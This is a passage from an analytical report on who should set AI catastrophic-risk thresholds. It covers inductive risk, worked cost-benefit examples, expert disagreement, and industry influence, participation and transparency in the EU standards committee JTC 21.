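Experts who stick to questions of fact may still be unable to avoid judgements about what matters. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gave the classic version of what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

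Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work. He would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be, before they switched on their first nuclear reactor, that it would not run out of control.

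Critics replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. For AI, the committee would estimate the probability of harm and elected politicians would decide whether it was acceptable. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who reports a probability of 0.01% has accepted the hypothesis that 0.01% is the right figure, and so must still judge whether the evidence is strong enough, given the consequences of being wrong.

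Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with some of the criticism of Rudner but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She argues that they cannot in practice avoid value judgements, because of the format in which they have to communicate their results. For example, a biologist might think that the chance of a disaster is "somewhere between 0.001% and 1%, probably nearer the bottom". If the committee's form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", she has to round her opinion up or down, and her choice may well depend on which mistake she would regret more.

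Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived Rudner's argument from 2000 onwards, distinguishes two roles that values can play. They play an indirect role when a scientist demands more evidence because an error would be serious, which Douglas accepts throughout scientific work. They play a direct role when someone believes a claim because it would be convenient if it were true, which she rules out in the weighing of evidence. On her view, a committee member may ask for a larger trial because a dangerous model could kill people, but may not call a trial reassuring because her employer needs to launch a product. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which role values are playing, since a member could say "the evidence is good enough" in either case.

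Facts, such as how many novices out of ten completed a laboratory procedure, still do not depend on anyone's values. Values also have little effect on a judgement when the evidence is overwhelming. They matter most when the evidence is limited and the result is close to the pass mark, and evidence about rare catastrophes is nearly always limited.

### A worked example: when to halt a model

A calculation with invented figures shows how much can depend on the value placed on an error's consequences. Let *C* be the cost of halting a model and *L* the loss if its release leads to a catastrophe, which happens with probability *p*. The expected loss from release is *p* × *L*. Someone who wants to minimise expected loss will therefore halt the model if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

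*p* > *C* / *L*.

Two committees agree that halting the model would cost $1 billion and that the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10,000. They disagree only about how to value the catastrophe.

| Value placed on the catastrophe | Halt if the probability exceeds | Expected loss from release at 0.01% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $100 million | Release |
| $100 trillion | 0.001% | $10 billion | Halt |

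The figures also illustrate Rudner's claim. The first committee will release a model if it is at least 99.9% sure that no catastrophe will follow, while the second requires at least 99.999%.

The two committees can easily reach values of *L* that differ a hundredfold even if they are picturing the same event. Suppose the event would kill 10 million people. A committee that counts $100,000 per death, perhaps because it looks only at lost earnings in poor countries, gets $1 trillion. A committee that counts $10 million per death gets $100 trillion, and no experiment can determine which figure is correct.

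The value of *C* is also open to dispute. The $1 billion might be the developer's lost revenue, but if a halt would also delay useful medicines, *C* should include the harm from that delay. Raising *C* to $20 billion would lift the second committee's threshold to 0.02%, and the committee would then release the model, so taking values into account does not always lead to stricter rules.

The formula also has no term for who bears the loss. Suppose the developer has assets of $50 billion and can't lose more than that, however many people die. For the developer, *C* / *L* is then 1/50, so halting is worthwhile only if the probability of a catastrophe is above 2%. That is 20 times the first committee's threshold and 2,000 times the second's. A company could estimate the probability honestly, weigh its own interests correctly and still take risks that are far too high for everyone else.

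The calculation also leaves out consent. It gives the same result for a test pilot and a child asleep under the flight path if both have the same chance of dying. Most people would want a much better reason for exposing the child, who never agreed to the risk.

A risk limit for individual models also leaves out how many models will be released. If developers release a hundred models, each with an independent 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. A committee could apply its limit correctly to every model while the total risk grew to a level that nobody had approved.

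The largest difficulty is estimating the probability. Decision theorists call uncertainty "deep" when no particular probability is defensible, and there is no track record of catastrophes caused by AI from which to calculate one. If credible estimates run from 0.0001% to 1%, both thresholds in the table lie within that range, and the formula cannot determine whether the risk is acceptable. Somebody then has to decide whether to act on the best guess or the worst credible estimate, which means deciding how cautious to be with other people's lives.

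### Whether AI experts agree, and for whom they work

Experts have a better claim to settle a factual question when they mostly agree on the answer. In the best-known surveys, experts disagreed about the overall danger from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave a lower chance.

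More discussion may not produce agreement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among forecasters chosen for their good records on other questions. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. The tournament predates today's models, and opinions may have shifted since. It also concerned AI in general, and experts would probably agree more about a narrower question, such as whether a particular model can correct a novice's mistakes in the laboratory.

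Davis and Schmidt call bias a highly contested concept even within technical fields, and they say methods for detecting and reducing it are far from settled.

When experts disagree, the method of combining their opinions can decide the outcome. Suppose that three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. Their average is about 0.34%, which is above the first committee's threshold of 0.1%, so the committee should halt the model. If it used the median, 0.01%, it should release the model. A statistician can explain how each method treats extreme opinions, but whether one alarmed expert should be able to stop a release is partly a judgement about whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to halt a safe one.

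If most of the available experts work for the companies that a threshold would bind, their agreement is harder to interpret. They might agree because the evidence is clear, or because they have similar reasons to want the same conclusion. People whose pay and friendships depend on a product may sincerely find reassuring evidence more convincing than outsiders do.

Excluding company staff would deprive the committee of the people who know unreleased models best. They can supply data, explain how a test went wrong and answer questions without voting on the pass mark. The committee can have outsiders repeat a sample of the tests. It can also ask members for their estimates before they hear anyone else's, and publish the full range so that readers can see whether company employees cluster at one end.

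*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the European Consortium for Political Research, offers three tests for expert bodies. Epistemic independence means freedom from undue influence by vested interests. Epistemic integrity means sound reasoning that draws on a wide enough range of expertise. The third test, the legitimate role of experts, concerns the balance between technical authority and democratic accountability. The paper accepts that delegation to experts can be justified, as with central banks, but finds serious shortcomings in the EU's arrangements for AI standards, partly because over half the members of JTC 21 represent corporate interests.

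An assessor should first check whether a body keeps to the proper role of experts, because the other two tests can only show that its expert opinion is trustworthy. An independent committee of outstanding biologists might estimate the chance of an epidemic well, but it would have no more right than anyone else to decide that a 0.01% chance is acceptable. A committee with a modest and proper role, such as designing a trial for a regulator, can still fail the independence test if a developer pays for its work and can withdraw the money after an unwelcome result.

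### Splitting the decision between a public authority and a technical body

A public authority could decide how much risk is acceptable and have a technical body design the test. British monetary policy works roughly like this. The government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet the target. The European Central Bank has more freedom, because the EU treaties require it to keep prices stable and it decided itself that this means 2% inflation.

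This division answers much of Estlund's objection, because voters could remove the people who set the limit. Biologists would no longer have to decide how much risk to life is acceptable, and the public would know where to complain if the limit were too lax or too strict. The technical body could still revise its tests quickly as models change, without asking parliament to reconsider the limit each time.

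But even when a legislature sets the risk limit, the assumptions experts use to turn it into a test affect what it permits. Suppose Parliament adopts the hypothetical threshold from the previous section, under which no model may add more than one chance in 10,000 per year of an attack that kills a thousand people, and asks a committee how far a model may raise novices' success rate. With the earlier assumptions of 50 attempts a year and a one-in-100,000 chance of success for each, a model that multiplies the success rate by *m* adds a yearly risk of 50 × (*m* − 1)/100,000, so *m* can be at most 1.2. If the committee assumes five attempts a year instead, *m* can be as high as 3, and the same limit permits a 200% increase in novices' success rate rather than 20%.

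The number of attempts is a factual matter, and intelligence agencies may know something about it. But if the evidence is compatible with both five attempts and fifty, choosing between them means deciding how cautious to be. Whoever chooses is then making the value judgement that parliament was supposed to make, in the form of a technical assumption.

The whole design of a test involves similar judgements. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the AI Act's rule that high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Using melanoma-detection software as an example, it identifies four choices: which performance measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and where to set the pass mark.

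The first choice can decide which of two models counts as better. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma. One model classifies everyone as healthy, so it is right 99.8% of the time but misses all 20 cancers. Another finds 19 of the cancers but wrongly flags 500 healthy people, so it is right about 95% of the time. Judged by simple accuracy, the first model is better, even though it is useless for detecting melanoma.

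The tester could give missed cancers more weight than false alarms. If a missed cancer counts as much as *U* false alarms, the first model's errors add up to 20*U* and the second's to *U* + 500, so the second is better if *U* is above about 26. Doctors can describe what happens to a patient whose melanoma goes untreated and how distressing a false alarm is, but medical data can't determine what *U* should be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such factor is controversial, because it assumes a death can be weighed against the efficient running of a health service.

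Combining several measures into one score can hide how they are weighted. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss the F-score, which combines the share of cancers that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A setting in the formula shifts the emphasis between the two, but not in proportion, so outsiders cannot easily work out what trade-off the developer made. Reporting each measure separately is more transparent, but the developer must then choose a pass mark for each one, and those choices also reflect its priorities.

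The choice of test data affects whose safety a test protects. A developer may match its sample to the population by sex and, separately, by ethnicity, and still have too few black women to show whether the software works for them. Balancing every combination of characteristics takes a very large dataset. With a smaller one, somebody has to choose which groups the results will be less reliable for.

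Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether medical software should have to match an average doctor or the best one to pass. The answer depends partly on what the software replaces. Software that takes over check-ups from dermatologists should perform better than they do, but a lower standard may be enough for a tool that only helps general practitioners decide whom to refer.

All four choices would arise in a test for biological danger. A committee could measure whether novices finish a laboratory procedure or how many weeks the model saves them. It would have to weigh missed dangers against restrictions on legitimate researchers. It might recruit history students or former brewery workers, who may get much further with the same help. It could compare the model with a search engine or with the AI models already on the market. If it always compares each model with the previous one, a series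 of small increases in what novices can do may pass, even though nobody would have allowed the total increase in a single step.

A public authority can therefore keep control only if it gives instructions about errors as well as a limit. It should say who has the burden of proof, how confident the testers must be and whether they should use central or cautious estimates. The technical body can then work out what those instructions require. If testers must be 95% confident that a model's safeguards fail on fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests, they need about 3,000 independent requests without a single failure. If the limit is one in 100,000, they need about 300,000. The authority may reconsider the limit or the confidence level when it sees these numbers.

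No authority can foresee every choice, so the technical body also needs a way to send choices back to it. In the example with novices, the body could report that the pass mark is 1.2 if there are 50 attempts a year and 3 if there are five, explain the evidence for each figure, and let the authority choose. This takes time and gives the experts some influence through the options they present, but at least the choice is visible. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly suggest that developers should document the value judgements behind their measures as well as the statistical weights.

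If a test suddenly reveals a serious problem, waiting for a public decision could be dangerous, so it makes sense to let a technical body halt the model for a fixed period, say 30 days, while the authority decides what to do. The technical body has a much stronger claim to order a short halt than to declare a model safe enough for everybody, because a mistaken halt usually wastes some money and time, whereas a mistaken release may be impossible to undo.

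The division of labour works least well when the public authority does not decide what risk is acceptable. Politicians may prefer not to put a number on acceptable deaths, and the European Commission gave JTC 21 no such number. Davis and Schmidt describe critics' view that this leaves standards bodies with a dilemma. These bodies can settle the open questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek consensus among groups whose interests may be too far apart for agreement.

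Standards bodies can also leave judgements about acceptable risk to the companies that provide the systems. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy to do this. For a catastrophic risk, the developer would then choose how much danger to impose on other people, and a regulator might not examine that choice until after the model's release.

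## Testing input: who takes part and who has a vote

A company that chooses its own safety limit does not have to give the people at risk any say. A committee may do better, but only if those people or their representatives can affect what it decides. A membership list is weak evidence of this, because someone can sit on a committee for years without influencing its standards. Yet critics and defenders of standards committees usually argue the point by counting members.

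### From the people affected to the text

An assessor should begin by listing the people affected. For the hypothetical threshold on biological weapons, the most obvious are developers and their customers. The list should also include patients, because a strict threshold may delay a medicine, and everyone who could catch a disease used as a weapon, including people who use no AI product. A farmer without an internet connection has at least as much to lose in an epidemic as a software engineer, and probably lives further from a hospital.

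The assessor should then find out who speaks for each group. EU law on standards recognises four interests that need special support: small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The farmer does not fit well into any of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), based on interviews with standards experts and campaigners, concluded that these categories cover only a fraction of the public interests that the AI Act affects. Public authorities could speak for everybody else in their own country, but only if they attend.

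An organisation may also represent people in name without knowing what they want. ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, once asked a coalition of fifteen groups working on AI policy how to reword some ambiguous legal requirements, and none replied. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) collects the views of national unions but has trouble interesting them in AI standards. Neither organisation is to blame, but this weakens their claim to speak for others. An assessor could ask a representative when she last consulted the people she represents and whether their answers ever changed her position.

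People who "take part" in a committee can have very different rights. In JTC 21 they divide roughly as follows.

| What a participant may do | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Comment on a finished draft | Anyone, through a national standards body, during the public enquiry |
| Attend drafting meetings and propose text | Experts registered with a national body, and recognised European organisations such as ANEC and ETUC |
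| Run a working group or edit a draft | Experts chosen as convenors or editors |
| Vote on the standard | National standards bodies |

A drafting role can matter more than a vote. In *Bias baked in*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties draws on his long experience of standard-setting. He says the drafting group often starts with an empty page and invites contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can supply the first text. Voters can only accept or reject what the drafters wrote. Even those who want a strict threshold may vote for a lax one if the alternative is none.

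The last and most revealing step is to ask who changed the text. ETUC's representative told the Ada Lovelace Institute that after he commented on a 60-page standard, only one footnote reflected his suggestions. ANEC worked on another standard for six years and changed one line. But David Filip, a technologist who takes part in JTC 21's work, said that even industry experts are lucky to get one to three lines into a final text. An assessor therefore has to compare how much each group changed.

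Suppose a committee received 400 comments from companies and accepted 120, and received 20 from public-interest groups and accepted 6. It accepted 30% from each and could truthfully say that it treated everyone alike, although companies made twenty times as many changes. The number of changes can also mislead, because changing "should" to "shall" in the clause on restricting access matters more than fifty grammar corrections. It makes more sense to pick the few clauses that determine how strict the threshold is and trace who proposed the wording, who objected and what happened next.

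### How national bodies fill the seats and cast the votes

Most JTC 21 experts join through a national standards body, such as AFNOR in France or DIN in Germany. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this process. For her doctoral thesis, Gornet registered with AFNOR, attended meetings of a JTC 21 working group and interviewed 16 of the committee's experts. Companies usually pay the national body an annual fee, while academics and small businesses are exempt.

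National bodies formally appoint the experts, but Gornet's interviewees described almost no selection. One said he was in no position to turn anybody away. Another had met people who joined a group on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to find out what it was.

Once registered, experts can join the working groups that draft the standards. They also meet in their own country in a "mirror committee", which agrees on a national position. A head of delegation then presents that position at JTC 21's plenary meetings and may not depart from it. Most decisions are made by consensus, which Gornet's interviewees understood as broad support without sustained and reasoned opposition. When a draft is finished, the national bodies vote on it, and larger countries' votes carry more weight.

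These rules favour companies with offices in many countries. A multinational can join a dozen mirror committees and help to shape a dozen votes, while a charity in Lisbon can help to shape only Portugal's. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. One of its anonymous sources recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to make the same point and turned out to have the same manager. One of Gornet's interviewees tells a nearly identical story about seven objections to a proposal. Both accounts may come from the same person, so they should probably count as one, but other people told both investigators that they had seen similar coordination.

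Older research suggests that the way a country organises its standard-setting can matter as much as money. For their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Western Europe. In ISO and IEC, which admit one national body per country, European companies tended to have more influence than American ones. Büthe and Mattli argued that this was because each European country had a single system that passed information down to companies early and carried their views up, while in the United States many competing organisations shared the work. In international accounting standards, American companies tended to have the advantage because they were used to dealing with one powerful national standard-setter.

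The survey predates today's AI companies, and it compared companies with each other, not with unions or charities. But it helps explain why an American company would want its European branches to join national bodies. It also suggests that a public-interest group with a good office in Brussels but weak partners elsewhere will struggle. ANEC's representative told the Ada Lovelace Institute that national bodies often lacked a consumer voice or disregarded it. Some of her national partners had lost their good standing by missing meetings.

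Few national bodies publish their members' names, but industry holds a majority on three that do. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, it supplied more than half of the French and British mirror committees on AI and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one, while civil society supplied 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. Because the votes come from these national committees, JTC 21 could have a perfectly balanced set of experts and still adopt standards based on positions that industry majorities had shaped at home.

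### Two counts of the same committee

The public argument has nevertheless been about JTC 21's own experts. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of 143 people involved in the committee. Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, or 55% in total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The remaining 29 presumably came mostly from public authorities and standards bodies.

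Two months later, a JTC 21 group that works on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. But the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had acknowledged in January that industry was still in the majority, and the membership can hardly have changed that much in two months.

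Both counts have weaknesses. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who described themselves, or were described by others, as members of JTC 21, and it could not confirm every name. The search also missed many members, since the Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 at the time. If there were exactly 200, the corporate share would fall to 39% if none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and rise to 68% if all of them did.

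The campaigners' search may overstate the share of consultants among JTC 21's members. Several of Gornet's interviewees explained that consultants use their work on standards to find clients, which gives them a reason to mention JTC 21 online. The campaigners saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention it.

The questionnaire replies may not represent the committee as a whole. The Commission does not report how many people answered, and members who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to reply. Suppose that 120 of 200 members came from industry and 80 did not. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second replied, there would be 36 replies from industry and 48 from other members. Members from outside industry would then account for 57% of the replies but only 40% of the committee.

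Even with perfect data, the choice of categories could produce both headlines. A committee might have 40 company staff, 15 consultants and 45 other people. A critic who groups the consultants with the company staff can accurately say that 55% of members are "corporate or consultancy". A defender who counts the consultants as independents can just as accurately say that 60% are "not company staff".

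Corporate Europe Observatory's figures can be read in the same two ways. Company staff were 54 of the 143, or 38%, so 62% were not company staff. If the questionnaire counted consultants as "independents", the classification of 24 people could explain the whole disagreement. The Commission does not say how the questionnaire classified them, so this is a guess.

A consultant whose main client is an AI company should be counted with the companies, while one who advises hospitals may not belong there. JTC 21's consultants do not have to disclose their clients, so outsiders cannot tell which group they belong in. It would be more honest to give the companies' share as a range, which in the imaginary committee is 40% to 55% of the seats, depending on whom the consultants work for.

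In a third count, Gornet looked up the employers of all 218 people registered with one working group and found that three in four came from the private sector. But she counted everyone outside government and universities as private, including trade unions, consumer groups and standards bodies. Multinational companies made up almost a third.

The Commission's figure of "more than half" also combines people with quite different roles. A computer science professor may be independent of industry, but nobody has asked her to speak for people at risk. Organised civil society made up only 9% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample.

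None of these counts show who writes the standards. One of Gornet's interviewees thought about fifteen people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work there and at most five wrote anything. With so few writers, companies could write almost all of a committee's text even if they held a minority of seats. Civil society members could also write more than their share of seats would suggest, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that the few who took part were very active in the working groups.

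### What keeps public-interest groups out or weak

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed only a small number of people, and did so before the AI Act became law. The interviewees mostly complained about time. ETUC's representative estimated that following one standard took two to ten hours a month for two to five years. At that rate, following one standard for each of the ten areas in the Commission's request would take 20 to 100 hours a month, and 100 hours is more than half of a full-time job.

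Formal rules kept other groups out. A group needed representatives in at least four member countries to join as a liaison organisation. It needed mandates from organisations in two-thirds of EU countries to qualify for EU funding as the representative of one of the four recognised interests, and the EU funded only one group for each interest. None of the civil society organisations at the Institute's workshop met that condition. A new group set up to represent people at risk from AI probably wouldn't meet it either.

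Gornet's 2024 interviews suggest that time and money were still the main obstacles to taking part. One expert who followed both the European and the international work had up to 11 hours of meetings a week, some late at night. Academics said they were risking their careers, because universities reward publications, and standards don't name their authors. Company experts do this work as part of their salaried jobs, often with colleagues to share it.

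A long argument is therefore harder on volunteers than on company staff. Several interviewees accused large companies of exploiting this by quarrelling over single words until other people gave up. An outsider can't easily tell this tactic from honest care about wording. But the effect on input is the same either way, because volunteers who leave lose their say without anybody voting to remove them.

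Some of the text also comes from international committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC standards. ANEC and ETUC have a right to take part in European standard-setting but no automatic right to join the international committees. If JTC 21 adopts an international text, the two groups become involved after others have made most of the choices.

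The EU pays for some participation. The European Commission's yearly grants average €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, which represents small companies. These sums cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. If an expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, ANEC's grant would pay for about 13 people to follow every kind of consumer product, and ETUC's would pay for three or four.

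An official evaluation found that EU funding covers most of these organisations' costs. The funding may still be insufficient, because a group that attends only the meetings it can afford can have most of its costs covered and still miss many meetings.

The grants have still given these groups some influence. According to the Commission, ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness, although ECOS mostly just monitors the work. Small Business Standards has a powerful position because it runs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But the small companies it represents have to comply with the rules themselves, so they may want clearer standards than large companies do without wanting stricter ones.

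### Testing the claim that industry is indispensable

The European Commission defends industry's central role because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people with technical skills and industry experience, and because companies are the main users of the results. The Commission also refuses to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and JTC 21 would lose their knowledge.

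This defence is partly convincing because company staff know unreleased models best, and a committee without them might write a test that nobody can run. Some of Gornet's interviewees from outside large companies agreed that industry's perspective was necessary, and one worried that precise but badly chosen requirements could kill an industry.

A committee can learn what it needs from companies without giving their staff a majority. Company representatives may also lack the relevant knowledge, because some companies send full-time standardisation specialists instead of the engineers who build the systems. One such specialist described himself to Gornet as technologically obsolete. If industry justifies its seats by what its staff know, an assessor should ask which facts each representative contributed that nobody else could have.

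Product standards offer some evidence of what happens when manufacturers dominate. ANEC's representative described to the Ada Lovelace Institute a lift standard written mainly by people from Europe's five leading lift manufacturers. They chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for people with poor sight, and the Commission declined to cite the standard. She said industry experts working on household appliances wanted to keep the usual limits on surface temperature, even though ANEC had brought evidence from burns hospitals that those limits were unsafe. The manufacturers might describe these cases differently, but if her account is right, they knew their products well and knew too little about the people who got hurt.

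The argument that companies should set a standard because they are its main users works for screw threads, since a manufacturer that adopts a bad thread suffers from it. But a limit on catastrophic risk mainly protects other people. Developers' use of the limit is a good reason to ask them what complying would cost and whether they could do it, but not to let them set the limit.

The Commission objects to conflict-of-interest rules on the assumption that a person with a conflict must leave the committee. A less strict rule would let that person stay as a non-voting adviser. In JTC 21, such a rule would have to apply in the national mirror committees, because that is where countries decide how to vote.

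Reducing industry's share would not necessarily make a threshold stricter. Gornet found that some civil society experts, like many companies, wanted standards to require documentation and transparency without setting technical limits. University computer scientists were more likely to want precise requirements. Small companies often wanted detailed instructions, while large ones preferred to keep their freedom. Better input would give the people at risk a real say, but they might ask for something other than a low threshold.

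### Funding, equal chambers and citizens' panels

The simplest remedy is to pay more people to take part. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed funding more kinds of organisation, giving grants to individual experts and creating a central hub to help groups contribute when they have time. Gornet's interviewees also suggested training and mentoring for newcomers. These measures would help public-interest groups that have good arguments but nobody free to attend meetings.

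Funding helps a group less when others can outvote it. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people on the imaginary committee speak for public-interest groups, and a government pays for 10 more. Public-interest representatives would then hold 20 of 110 seats, or 18%. They could draft more text and catch more mistakes, but they could not stop the others from adopting a lax threshold by majority vote. They might also hesitate to delay a standard that their funder wants quickly.

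Equal voting chambers deal with that problem. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsible forestry, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. It gives each chamber a third of the votes, however many members the chamber has, and splits those votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries. If the 55 company staff and consultants on the imaginary committee formed one of three chambers, their share of the votes would fall from 55% to 33%.

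Much would then depend on the majority required. If a proposal needs just over half of all the votes, two chambers can together outvote the companies. If it needs a majority in every chamber, each chamber has a veto, which is most useful to whoever is content with the outcome when there is no agreement. If companies may release models without a threshold, they could safely block one. If they may not, people who oppose any release could block it instead. The committee's founders would have to settle what happens in a deadlock before anyone could say whom the chambers favour.

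Chambers also make membership of a small group more valuable. If 10 people share a third of the votes, each has 3.3%, compared with 0.6% for each of the 55 in the corporate chamber. A company would have a strong incentive to fund a friendly charity, and the dispute over how to classify consultants would become one over which chamber may admit them. In JTC 21, equal chambers among the experts would not change the final vote. To change it, national bodies would have to adopt chambers themselves, and public-interest groups would then need enough people to fill seats in dozens of countries.

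Neither remedy reaches people whom no organisation represents, but a citizens' panel chosen by lot might. Organisers usually adjust the sample for characteristics such as age, sex and region, and they give members time to question experts and discuss the evidence. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 randomly chosen members and an appointed chair, recommended in 2017 that the country relax its abortion law. Voters approved the change in a referendum the following year.

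A panel like this could consider how much longer patients should wait for a medicine to reduce the risk of an engineered epidemic. It would be much less useful for deciding how many novices a trial needs. Its members have no product to sell or client to keep, though whoever writes their briefing papers can steer them. Small minorities may also be missing. If 2% of people have an illness that makes an infection especially dangerous, there is a 13% chance that a random panel of 100 will include none of them, so the organisers would have to invite such people to give evidence.

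The Irish panel gave advice, and parliament and the voters made the decision. For a risk threshold, that is a better model than letting the panel decide, because its members serve only temporarily and nobody can vote them out. People in other countries would have no reason to think a panel drawn from one nation spoke for them. A panel drawn from many countries would represent those at risk better, but there is no world parliament to receive its advice.

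A legislature willing to set the risk limit could ask a citizens' panel for advice and leave a technical committee to design the test. If no legislature will set the limit and a private committee has to, equal chambers are worth the trouble because they stop companies from outvoting everybody else. Under either arrangement, public-interest groups would need funding to give evidence on the test and to fill any seats they have in a chamber.

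## Testing throughput: how the rules are drafted and who can check them

Most people at risk from a dangerous model will never sit on the committee that sets risk thresholds, however fairly it allots seats, so they have to judge its work from outside. Throughput legitimacy depends on how much of that work they can see, whether anyone answers their objections, and who can make the committee reconsider.

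### Five checks

Schmidt's five parts of throughput are too general to grade a committee on, so each needs a sign that an outsider can look for. The table lists these signs beside the six principles for international standards that a World Trade Organization committee adopted in 2000: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries.

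| Part of throughput | What to look for | Nearest WTO requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The body meets its deadlines and corrects faulty rules quickly. | Standards should meet current needs, and the body should review obsolete ones. |
| Accountability | The body gives written reasons for rejecting comments, and somebody outside the drafting group can hear an appeal and change the result. | The body should take written comments into account. |
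| Transparency | The body publishes agendas, minutes and drafts, along with members' employers and clients. | The body should publish its work programme and finished standards, and supply drafts for comment. |
| Inclusiveness | Every interested group gets the papers in time to study them and can speak before the drafters settle the main points. | Relevant bodies in all WTO countries should have a meaningful chance to contribute. |
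| Openness | People who are not members can comment, and can do so early. | Membership should be open to relevant bodies from all WTO countries. |

The WTO exists to keep trade open, and its principles mostly protect suppliers and countries from unfair treatment. They include no duty to publish minutes or declare interests, no right to a reasoned answer and no route of appeal. A committee could treat every company equally, as the principle of impartiality requires, and still ignore people who sell nothing. The principle of coherence, under which bodies should avoid duplicating each other's work, might discourage a second body from writing a stricter threshold.

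Some of the signs in the table are easy to fake. A committee can answer every comment with "noted", so an assessor should read a sample of the replies, starting with replies about the clauses that set how strict the threshold is. Suppose a public health association objects that a trial with ten novices in each group is too small. A useful reply might be that recruiting a hundred would delay each test by four months, so the committee has instead required the developer to prove that the success rate is below a fixed limit. The association may still disagree, but a statistician can check whether the alternative would catch a dangerous model.

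Committees often object that members would speak less frankly if their discussions became public. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings would be released after a delay of several years. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the meetings before and after that change. They found that publicity made less experienced members prepare more thoroughly but made them more conformist, and that the benefit probably outweighed the harm.

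Instead of transcripts, a standards committee can publish minutes that record which options it considered, why it chose one and how the members voted, without attributing every remark. The worry about frankness also doesn't justify hiding who employs the members, because a list of employers doesn't reveal what anybody said.

### What outsiders can see of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more to inform people about AI standards than was customary for other standards. JTC 21 has a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness, with about 500 subscribers at the time. Readers can learn from these which standards are coming, but not what the drafts contain. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

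Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents should not leave the participating organisations. Members read them on a platform that requires a personal login. In December 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission about the missing minutes and list of participants. The Commission replied in January 2025 that transparency was one of the WTO's principles and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which all participants must respect.

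Under the same code, participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes may not reveal the other participants' identities or employers without prior consent. Many organisations have similar rules, with good reason, since an engineer may be more willing to admit that her employer's tests are poor if nobody will quote her. But the rule covers what participants repeat from a discussion, and does not explain why CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members and their employers.

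Even the Commission cannot look up the experts' employers, because the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The same platform holds the results of the questionnaire that the Commission cites in the dispute over JTC 21's membership, along with proposals for making the committee more inclusive. Outsiders therefore cannot check the figures or read the proposals.

Anybody may comment during the public enquiry, but it starts only once the drafters have a finished text. By then they have chosen a structure and argued over the wording, sometimes for years, and will probably resist a comment that would require them to start again. Comments also go through the national standards bodies, whose committees normally decide which ones to pass on, so an objection may never reach the drafters.

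When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They attend meetings and explain the law, but do not draft. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have helped different groups to take part. These arrangements make the committee more accountable to the Commission, which can refuse to cite a finished standard, but they benefit people outside only if the Commission acts on what it learns.

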